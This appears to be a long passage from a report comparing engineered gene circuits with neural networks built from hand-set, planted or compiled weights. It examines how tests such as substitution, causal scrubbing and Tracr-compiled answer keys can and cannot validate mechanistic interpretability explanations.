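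Elowitz and Leibler's simulation included only reactions in the ring, so it matched the irregular behaviour while leaving out some of the causes. Its general lesson, that chance events matter in cells, was correct. But a researcher who took the match as proof that the ring produced all the noise would have been wrong.

Potvin-Trottier and colleagues then removed the repressors' tags as well, although the original equations favoured them. All the cells still oscillated. They found that in single cells, one repressor builds up, its production stops, and its level then falls until the next gene switches on. This differs from the smooth curves of a textbook oscillator, and it makes similar lifetimes for protein and mRNA much less important.

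Removing the tags reduced the noise in the timing only slightly. The remaining problem was that the gene TetR controlled switched on only when almost no TetR was left, so the timing depended on the loss of the last few molecules. Extra binding sites could bind those molecules. The original reporter plasmid, which was meant only to make the oscillations visible, had carried such sites all along, so it had been steadying the oscillations as well as disturbing them. When the researchers put a plasmid with these sites back, the circuit ran for about 18 periods before drifting by half a period, compared with 5.5 for the earlier version with tagged repressors.

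### The dual-feedback oscillator

The second circuit, from Jeff Hasty's group, has two genes with identical promoters. One gene makes an activator, AraC, which increases the activity of both promoters, and the other makes a repressor, LacI, which reduces it. The activator drives up production of both proteins until the repressor shuts it down, and the cycle starts again once their levels have fallen. Researchers can adjust the strength of each effect by adding two chemicals called inducers.

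In 2002, Hasty and colleagues published equations for such a circuit. The equations gave robust oscillations only for a small range of parameters, but the group later reported that it was "difficult to find inducer levels at which the system did not oscillate". Two other observations also did not fit the equations.

Although the model had predicted oscillations, Hasty and his co-authors concluded that the oscillations "did not necessarily validate the model". They re-examined its assumptions and found that they had left out a biochemical process whose importance they had underestimated. Through an unintended interaction with the host cell, this process coupled the activator to the repressor after the cell had made them, and the coupling was central to the circuit's robustness.

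Such a coupling can arise when tagged proteins compete for the enzymes that destroy them. *Customizing cellular signal processing by synthetic multi-level regulatory circuits* (2023) describes how circuits that share a cell's limited supply of these enzymes overload it and start to affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enzymes can destroy 100 tagged proteins a minute and take them at random. If only 100 repressors are waiting, the enzymes can destroy them all in a minute. If 300 activators are waiting too, the enzymes destroy only about 25 repressors in the first minute. The activator therefore makes the repressor last longer, an effect that no arrow in the circuit diagram represents. *Bacterial degrons in synthetic circuits* (2022) explains that such queues lengthen the delay in a feedback loop and, depending on their size, can strengthen or suppress oscillations.

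Hasty's group noticed the error because the circuit oscillated at doses where the equations implied it should not. If they had tested only the doses for which the equations gave oscillations, they would have seen oscillations every time and had much less reason to doubt the model.

### Can a model put a mechanism back together?

The philosophers of science Bechtel and Abrahamsen are more confident about what models can show. They divide research on a mechanism into decomposition, which finds the parts and what they do, and recomposition, which works out how the parts behave together. People can follow a sequence of steps in their heads, but not several feedback loops running at once, so recomposition requires equations and simulations. Circadian rhythm researchers, for example, used models to test whether their proposed mechanisms could keep oscillating.

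Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that a model's equations may leave out critical components. They still hold that a model shows the effects of organisation, in that if a real system had the model's parameter values, it should behave as the model does. Knuuttila and Loettgers object that engineered circuits are the closest anyone has come to building such a model in a cell, and that the circuits behaved differently from the model.

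Bechtel and Abrahamsen could reply that the cell contained an interaction missing from the equations, so it never realised the model. This reply would save their claim but make it much less useful. To apply the claim to a particular cell, a researcher would first have to know that nothing outside the model makes a difference, which is a large part of what she is trying to find out. Researchers can still use equations to work out what a hypothesis implies, and both groups of builders returned to theirs to explain what had surprised them.

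Engineers who build circuits from standard parts also assume that the parts are modular, meaning that they do the same thing wherever they are used. *Build to understand* takes the optimistic view that engineers can study a common pattern of gene regulation in isolation from the larger networks that contain it. But the dual-feedback oscillator's robustness depended on its host, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on modularity.

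Even a complete diagram of a circuit's intended connections may not determine what the circuit does. Sprinzak and Elowitz describe an experiment in which Guet and colleagues built circuits from three regulatory genes, each controlled by one of five promoters, which allows 125 combinations. They measured how the circuits responded to two chemicals. Some circuits with the same diagram computed different functions, and some with different diagrams computed the same one. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who lists the attention heads in a circuit and the connections between them may still not know what the circuit computes.

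The engineered circuits give a how-possibly explanation of natural clocks. The repressilator shows that a ring of repressors can oscillate in a real cell, which the equations alone could not show, but it does not show that any natural clock works that way. Its three genes don't occur together in any known organism, and natural circadian clocks seem to use activators as well as repressors.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that an experimental system is made of the same material as its target. Knuuttila and Loettgers report Mary Morgan and Francesco Guala's view that experiments carry more weight than simulations because the two share the same material and the same kinds of causes. Wendy Parker replies that they need to be similar in the relevant respects, and that sharing a material doesn't guarantee this.

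In 2007 Buldú and colleagues built an electronic repressilator, a ring of three elements with voltages in place of protein levels. It oscillated regularly despite electrical noise. But nobody has worked out how its parameters correspond to those of the genetic circuit, so we can't use it to establish how cells oscillate regularly despite noise.

### From cells to neural networks

The biologists and philosophers drew no conclusions about neural networks from these cases, so the comparison that follows is this report's analysis. The result differs depending on whether the network's maker sets every weight or leaves some to be set by training.

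The repressilator's equations are a simplified description of a cell, and the cell can do things the equations leave out. In a neural network with hand-set weights, the weights and architecture together fix the whole computation. If the network gives the right output, the reason lies in numbers its maker wrote down, because there is no host cell to add a coupling.

Her explanation of those numbers can still be wrong. Suppose she stores "the text is French" in the residual stream as the vector (1, 0) and "the noun is plural" as (0.6, 0.8). A later component takes the dot product of the stream with (0.6, 0.8) and treats the noun as plural if the result exceeds 0.5. On French text with a singular noun the result is 0.6, so the component treats the noun as plural. The two variables interact because they share a stream, much as two proteins interact because they share an enzyme. Unlike Hasty's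 group, who had to learn something about bacteria to explain their surprise, she can find the interaction by doing arithmetic on numbers she chose, and she can remove it by using (0, 1) in place of (0.6, 0.8).

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. When researchers plant a circuit and train the other weights, gradient descent can play the role of the host cell, because it may add any route to the right answer that reduces the error, even one that isn't in the design. Even a network that starts from a known program can change in this way, as Tracr's makers found when they used training to compress a compiled transformer. Researchers therefore can't conclude from correct outputs alone that the planted circuit produces them.

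The dual-feedback oscillator suggests a better test, looking for success where the design implies failure. For a planted circuit, the test is to ablate it, as with B in the invented network. If part of the score remains, training has added another route, and the planted circuit is not a complete answer key. Running the intact network on more text would never reveal that other route.

Surprises in a partly trained network can also be evidence about other trained networks. Biologists learned about cells from noise in the repressilator because natural gene circuits work in cells too. Similarly, an unplanned route in a partly trained network shows something that gradient descent can do, and gradient descent also produced the networks that researchers want to explain. By Parker's standard, this is a relevant similarity that a hand-set transformer lacks, even if its architecture is identical to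 the target's. The route is still only a how-possibly explanation of any particular target, which may differ in size or training data, so researchers have to look for the same route in the target itself.

Unplanned contributors should at least be easier to find in a neural network than in a cell, because researchers can read a network's activations without a reporter and without disturbing the computation. Biologists needed sixteen years and better equipment to discover how the repressilator's reporter was affecting it.

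## Rebuilding a learned mechanism with hand-set weights

While researchers who plant a circuit start with the mechanism, others start with a network trained in the ordinary way. They work out how it does something, write their explanation as weights or code, and compare the result with what the network learned.

### A hand-built curve detector

An early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its layers contains ten neurons that respond to curves, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds these neurons, mostly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The network applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image. In the 5 × 5 grid that links a simple curve detector to a later one of similar orientation, the positive weights form a curve. The later neuron therefore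 responds when the simpler detectors respond to a suitably angled piece of curve at each point along the arc. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce its response. Detectors for other orientations use the same pattern of weights, rotated.

This regularity makes the mechanism short enough to write as a program. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of an artificial network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers and ending in curve detectors. Olah offered it as a check that the researchers weren't fooling themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial network with InceptionV1 by showing drawn curves to both. The artificial neurons approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

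This shows that the mechanism they described can detect curves with roughly the right preferences for radius and orientation, but the artificial and natural neurons could still differ in other ways. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that the natural neurons respond to curves of almost any colour, brightness or texture. Short lines perpendicular to the curve also excite them, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift their response by several standard deviations, and an artificial neuron without this sensitivity would detect curves better but match the natural neurons less closely.

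A hand-built copy also leaves out whatever its builders missed. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the original circuit has many small weights whose role they did not understand, and a network built from their understanding can't show what those weights do. The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into features that need not line up with single neurons, and found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps. Someone who rebuilt the layer one neuron at a time could match every neuron they examined without discovering these features.

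### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The main network had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them. It answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

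The researchers concluded that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, as one adds hours on a clock face. It uses several circles at once. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. For 100 + 20 on circle 14, the calculation goes like this:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Leaving out whole turns, 100 sits at 140.2°, with cosine −0.77 and sine 0.64. The number 20 sits at 172.0°, with cosine −0.99 and sine 0.14.
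2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum's angle. The cosine is cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, which is 0.76 − 0.09 = 0.67. The sine is sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb, which is −0.63 − 0.11 = −0.74.
3. The final weights score every possible answer c by computing cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc. The cosine and sine of wc are fixed numbers, so this step needs only multiplication by weights and addition. For c = 7 the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.

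One circle is not enough to single out the right answer, 7. On circle 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found direct evidence of this calculation in the trained network. The final weights read the MLP layer's activations along ten directions, a cosine direction and a sine direction for each circle. Along the cosine direction for circle 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, which is very nearly a multiple of the identity in step 2. A single term proportional to cos w(a+b) explained 93.2% of the variation along that direction. When they removed all ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

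*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) recounts that similar networks may learn either this mechanism, now called the "clock", or another called the "pizza", depending on how they use attention. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the analysis to a quite different network, an image generator that adds pictures of numbers, and found the same trigonometric identities.

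### When an idealised part does better than the learned one

Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the cosines and sines of one circle explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Each formula has at most 15 coefficients but covers 12,769 pairs of inputs, so the good fit is informative. They then replaced the activations of these neurons with the values from the formulas and left the other 79 neurons alone. The network's loss, which measures its error, rose by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy did not change.

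Next they made a stricter replacement, keeping only the terms for cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) on the five circles, which are the terms they claim the network uses. The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸.

This was a tiny change in absolute terms. A loss this small roughly equals the average probability that the network assigns to wrong answers. That probability fell from about one in 4 million to one in 18 million, so the network assigned even more probability to answers it already got right.

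Nanda and colleagues took the improvement as validation of their account. It is evidence that these terms are enough for the task, but also that they don't fully describe what the neurons contribute. If they did, keeping only those terms would have changed nothing. The improvement shows that the discarded terms also affected the output, making it slightly worse.

The experiment does not show what the discarded terms were. They may be left over from memorisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarises the experiment, says that noise from the memorised solution interferes with the general algorithm during training, and some of that noise may remain in the finished network. Another possibility is that the neurons only approximate the products in step 2. Someone would have to examine the discarded terms to decide between these explanations.

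The omission matters little for explaining how a transformer can add, but it matters more for explaining why this transformer gives exactly the outputs it does, including its small errors. A researcher who wants the second explanation should compare the altered network with the original rather than with the correct answers, so that even an improvement counts as a mismatch. Nanda and colleagues made one such comparison and found that a weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the original network's logits.

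The account of the MLP layer also had a gap. Step 2 requires multiplying cosines and sines, but a neuron in this network only adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how such neurons produce the products. Their formulas describe what the neurons output, so putting the formulas into the network could not test any claim about how the neurons compute those outputs. The precise shape of the learned weights also remained a research question. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) notes that earlier work on related networks had established that the weights were periodic but had not systematically described their waveform.

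### What a copy that runs on its own can show

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that let a small network without attention do modular addition. With these weights, the network is right 100% of the time without any training. Ordinary training finds approximately the same weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) does the same for sums of several numbers and reports that trained networks learn "qualitatively similar" weights.

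These cases are persuasive because the hand-set weights resemble the learned ones. A perfect score alone is little evidence of which mechanism a model uses. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist, runs a public contest to make the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62, and both got every test sum right. Twenty hand-coded entries had perfect scores, and their designers had found several different ways to carry digits. Such an entry is a how-possibly explanation. Papailiopoulos calls it a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find that solution.

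A solution for one architecture may also be wrong for another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with one MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. One-layer transformers used far fewer, like the five in Nanda and colleagues' network. Both kinds of network can give the right answer to every sum.

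The curve detectors, the formula for modular addition and the replaced neurons illustrate tests of different strength:

| Test | What has to agree | How a wrong account can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | Activations of the built and learned parts, on chosen inputs | The parts differ on other inputs, or produce the same responses in different ways |
| Same output from a free-standing copy | Final answers | Another mechanism gives the same answers |
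| Substitution inside the trained network | The whole network's output before and after the replacement | The rest of the network compensates, or never needed the part |

Substitution is usually the most demanding test because the learned components must be able to use the hand-built part's output. If the part stored the right variable in the wrong direction or at the wrong scale, the later layers would not process it correctly, whereas a free-standing copy can use any format its maker likes. But checking only the final output after a substitution can miss differences that comparing activations would reveal, so it makes sense to check both the output and the activations.

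### The induction-head account and its revision

A plausible account of a mechanism can work when someone builds it and still leave out much of what a trained network does. The best example concerns induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps predict "ley".

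An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend. It then copies information, called the value, from the positions it attends to. In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer first records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head's query is the current token, "urs", which matches the key at "ley", where the earlier head has recorded "urs". The induction head then copies the value at that position, the token "ley", to the output.

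This mechanism would continue repeated sequences if someone set its weights by hand. The attention patterns of real induction heads also match the account, and researchers usually recognise the heads by these patterns. The account could therefore pass the first two tests in the table.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a stricter test. Any account of a mechanism implies that some activations could change without affecting the behaviour. The researcher replaces all of those activations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour survives. This is an interchange intervention on everything that is irrelevant according to the account, including separate inputs to the same head. The replacements are activations that the network really produces, unlike the formulas used for modular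 addition.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, one of the posts, applied the test to a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. On tokens where induction is especially useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. A complete account should restore the difference of 0.053.

Tested separately, the claim about the value restored 90% of the difference, the claim about the key 79% and the claim about the query 51%. All three together restored only 35%, for a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then added what the account had left out:

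| What the account lets the induction heads use | Loss difference restored |
|---|---|
| Current token for the query, previous-token head for the key, copied token for the value | 35% |
| Also the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for both query and key | 76% |
| Also three first-layer heads, treated as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

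The revisions make sense in hindsight. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, so the induction heads can learn to use the changed version. Matching several tokens is more reliable than matching one, since "D" followed by "urs" is a better sign of "Dursley" than "urs" alone. The three heads in the last row often attend to earlier copies of the current token, but all copies have the same embedding, so the output is much the same as if these heads attended only to the current token.

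A higher percentage does not always mean a better explanation. Leaving those three heads and the previous-token head untouched restored 91%, but the researchers preferred to look for a more specific account, which restored 86%. An account that treats everything as important would restore 100% and explain nothing. Even the 86% account mostly identifies which information the heads use, and explains less about what they compute from it.

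When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original induction-heads paper to guess the standard account's low score, their guesses were roughly right. The account had been a useful summary, and the test measured how much it left out. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later refined the account again with a related method, which tests whether a behaviour depends only on a stated set of paths through the network.

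### Replacing learned parts with code

In the early studies, people did the interpreting and the building. The group that studied InceptionV1 expected the curve detectors to take a week, but they took months. Much of this work is now automatic. Several hand-coded entries in Papailiopoulos's contest came from people working with AI coding agents. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) goes further by giving a language model a network's weights as text, with no way to run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude, allows between 5 and 50 batches of test data in some experiments but forbids automated searches over the weights. Weights found by trial and error would effectively be learned, so they would not show that the model understood the mechanism.

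In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite whole small transformers, trained in the ordinary way, as programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Compilers such as Tracr do the reverse and turn programs into weights. The first translation preserves the network's behaviour almost exactly but can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes whatever has no effect and tries to replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "the two tokens are equal", which reduced that program to three lines.

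Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a program gets no credit for being right where the network is wrong. They succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle inputs longer than those it saw in training, and for none of the three on which no network could. Among formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 whose networks handled longer inputs and for none of the other three.

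They suggest that the networks they couldn't decompile rely on tangled mechanisms that no short program can capture. They may be right, but they accept that the method can also miss an existing simple program. It failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs, in at least one case because a technical simplification in the translation didn't work. So a failed decompilation is weaker evidence about a network than a successful one.

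The standard induction-head account was one of the successes. In a network trained to copy strings without repeated tokens, the program records the previous token at each position, finds the position where that record equals the current token, and outputs the token there. The same account restored only 35% of the loss difference in Redwood's language model. The two results use different measures, but the tasks also differ. If no token occurs twice, matching one token always finds the right place, so looking further back doesn't help. For strings in which only pairs of tokens are unique, one of the extracted programs used three-token sequences. A mechanism confirmed in one trained network may therefore be too simple for another, even when both have induction heads.

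For larger language models, researchers have so far replaced individual parts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write Python programs that predict where an attention head attends, given only the text. Claude wrote one for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total, and the researchers then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. To score a program, they divided the overlap between its attention pattern and the real one by the two patterns' combined extent. If a head puts 70% of its attention on one word and 30% on another, and the program predicts 50% each, the overlap is 0.8 and the combined extent is 1.2, so the score is 67%. The best programs averaged 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3B, the largest model.

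The researchers then inserted the programs into the models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. The programs determined only where each head attended. The learned weights still determined what information each head copied, so the experiment does not test an explanation of the whole head.

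Hayes and colleagues also ran two controls. In the first, they gave heads programs of the wrong type, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. In the second, they deleted the heads, which did less damage than the wrong programs. In TinyLlama, a model with 704 heads, deletion worked as well as the right programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The damage from wrong programs therefore doesn't show that the right ones captured something essential. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token of the text and contribute very little, so the right program has almost nothing to preserve. A wrong program can still do harm by making such a head copy information the model doesn't need.

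The outcome also depended on the metric. In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level tested, but on question-answering tasks the two methods performed almost the same until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted. Up to that point, good answers after a substitution were no evidence that the programs had captured anything the task required.

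## Transformers compiled from programs

Setting weights by hand is slow, and the builder has to start again for every new mechanism. With a compiler, the researcher only has to write a short program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name, built at Google DeepMind.

### A programming language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) to allow only the kinds of steps that a transformer's layers can perform. For example, a RASP program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

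The basic unit is the sequence operation, a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Two of these come with the language. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Programmers make new sequence operations out of old ones in two ways:

- **Elementwise operations** change the value at each position without looking at the others. Multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. In a transformer, this is a job for an MLP layer.
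- **Select and aggregate** move information between positions. `select` compares every position with every other and records which pairs meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and each position selects itself and everything before it, the result is 10, 15, 20. In a transformer, this is a job for an attention head. The selection determines where the head attends, and the aggregation determines what it brings back.

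Weiss and colleagues' software calculated how many layers and heads a program needs, given that each head has to come after whatever it reads, but it did not produce weights. They then trained ordinary transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks. The best networks for seven of the tasks were more than 99.5% accurate, and the best network for the other was 96% accurate.

However, the learned attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. Sorting was the clearest mismatch. The RASP program for it needs two layers, but transformers with one layer averaged 99.0%. They seem to have exploited the small alphabet by counting each token and writing out the sorted list from the counts. The program therefore correctly shows one way a transformer could sort, but it doesn't describe how these transformers did it.

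The networks could learn the programs' mechanisms when trained to do so. For three of the harder tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues added a training penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. The networks still reached more than 99% accuracy, and their attention patterns were similar to the program's.

### From a program to weights

The main example in the Tracr paper is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

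```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction.

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the program to draw a graph of which operation depends on which. Here, `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`, and `is_x` depends on `tokens`.
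2. It lists the values that each operation could return. The list is always finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. If their inputs and outputs are categories, these blocks work as lookup tables. Select-aggregate pairs become attention heads.
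4. It assigns the parts to layers so that each one comes after the parts it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
5. It lays out the residual stream and gives every variable its own dimensions, which no other variable may use at any layer. At this stage the network exists in an intermediate language, called Craft, in which each dimension has a label.
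6. It converts the labelled version into ordinary weight matrices.

A variable is encoded as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension, which contains the number itself.

Some RASP programs have no direct translation. RASP lets a programmer select positions that meet either of two conditions, but an attention head can't do this in general. Adding the scores for the two conditions fails because a position that meets both gets 2, while a position that meets only one gets 1. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, and Tracr makes the differences between scores very large to get clean selections, so the head would ignore the position that meets only one condition. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice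 of weights for a single head works, except in special cases. Tracr therefore rejects such programs, and the programmer has to rewrite them.

### One string, layer by layer

The compiled network for the example has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the token, its position, and a constant 1 that the layers use in their calculations. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which both start at 0. The table follows the input "x a c x" through the network. The input comes after a start token, which Tracr always requires.

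| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x`, from the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that the head attends to | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Attention on each of them | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two of the network's four layers do nothing. Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, but this program has nothing to move between positions until it has marked the "x" tokens, so the first attention layer adds nothing to the stream. The first MLP layer reads the token and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer averages `is_x` over the selected positions, so the last position gets (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The second MLP layer adds nothing, and the network outputs `frac_prevs`.

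A real attention head never gives a token exactly zero attention, so the averages can't be exact, but Tracr gets very close. It gives selected positions a score of 1, unselected positions 0 and the start token 1/2, then multiplies all the scores by 100. A token's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its score. At "a", the two selected positions score 100 and the start token scores 50, so the start token gets about 2 × 10⁻²² (e⁻⁵⁰) times as much attention as either of them. The start token matters only when a position selects nothing, because it then has the highest score and the head attends to it by default.

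### Light training changed what the labels meant

Trained networks don't reserve separate dimensions for every variable. To get something more realistic, and to study superposition in a network with known features, Lindner and colleagues squeezed compiled networks into smaller residual streams. They inserted a matrix W that translates between the original stream, with D dimensions, and a smaller one with d. They used the same W at every layer, froze all the other weights and trained W by gradient descent to minimise

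average over inputs x of [ L_out(x) + Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))² ].

Here L_out measures how far the compressed network's final output is from the original's, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are the outputs of layer i in the original and compressed networks. The second term penalises the compressed network when its layer outputs differ from the original's, even if its final output is the same.

The network for the fraction of "x" tokens could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the variables that the task needs mostly had their own dimensions. The network dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", since the program only checks whether a token is "x". It stored the positions in overlapping directions, as one would expect from work on superposition for features that never occur together. Standard principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations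 vary most, did not separate the information the task needs from the rest.

The sorting network gave a more troubling result. Its program finds where each number belongs by counting how many numbers are smaller. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2. At the 3, the first head attends equally to the two smaller numbers and the start token, so the start token gets 1/3 of the attention. The head copies only this share, and the next MLP layer converts it to a count, 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2. Positions are numbered from 0, so the 3 belongs at position 2, the last place. A second head then moves every number to its target position. The compiled network treats the target position as categorical, so it encodes position 2 as (0, 0, 1).

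After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean they always pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network seemed to store as a single number instead of as one category per position. This happened even though they had trained only W and penalised differences at every layer.

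Whether the answer key is still usable depends on what a researcher wants to check with it. The compressed network apparently still computed a target position and moved each number there, so the program may still describe it correctly, but the compiler's labels no longer did. If a tool reported that the network stores the target position as a number, a researcher using the original labels would mark this correct finding wrong. The network's accuracy alone would not have revealed the change, just as the dual-feedback oscillator's oscillations did not show that its makers' equations were right.

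Lindner and colleagues call the result both a setback for adding compression to the compiler and an opportunity. If training changes a known mechanism, the change may show which representations are natural for networks, and researchers can study it without reverse-engineering a whole network. The point is fair, but gradient descent here had to work around frozen weights that people had designed. A network that learns to sort from scratch might represent positions differently from both the compiled model and the compressed one.

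### Is passing on a compiled network a minimum bar?

The case for compiled networks rests on an analogy with microscopes. Someone who invents a lens can check it by looking at a familiar shape, but interpretability researchers have had to test their tools on networks that nobody understood. Compiled networks let them check their tools against known mechanisms. Lindner and colleagues also suggest tests that substitute compiled parts into trained networks, and they report that another group had already used Tracr to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically.

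Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that compiled networks differ from trained language models. Compiled networks have no superposition unless someone adds it. Each variable lines up with individual dimensions of the residual stream, so a person can often read the mechanism directly from the activations. RASP programs return definite answers, whereas circuits in language models often make some next tokens slightly more likely and others less likely. Attention in RASP is also binary, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model. They therefore recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

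A tool can pass a test on a compiled network and still fail on a trained one. Suppose a crude tool lists which dimensions of the stream change at each layer. On the example network, it would correctly report that the first MLP layer writes one variable and the second attention layer writes another. On a trained network, it would be useless because every layer changes almost every dimension. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the compiled network's stream to hide its structure. This would spread each variable over many dimensions without changing the computation, so the crude tool would no longer pass.

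It is less clear whether every sound method has to pass. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that it does, because a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret the much simpler ones that Tracr produces. If so, any failure would disqualify a method. But Lindner and colleagues warn that a method might rely on features that only trained networks have, and the sorting network is a plausible example.

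Many attribution methods estimate a variable's importance from the effect of a very small change to it. In the sorting network, the second head finds the number whose target position matches the place it is filling. Reducing the 1 that encodes this target position to 0.99 lowers the number's score from 100 to 99. The start token still scores 50, so the head still gives the number all of its attention to more than twenty decimal places. The output does not change, so the method would rate the target position as unimportant, although the whole computation depends on it. An interchange intervention, which replaces one target position with another, would show its importance.

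Despite this failure, the method may still work on trained networks, whose attention is often spread more evenly. The multiplier of 100 is Tracr's default, and the sorting program doesn't require it. With a multiplier of 10, the same small change would reduce the number's share of the attention from 99.32% to 99.25%, which is easy to measure, and the network would still sort correctly. A researcher could therefore compile the network with each multiplier. If the method worked only with the smaller one, the extreme attention scores would be the cause of the failure, and the researcher would next check how many heads in the trained network have scores like that. The method would be unreliable for those heads.

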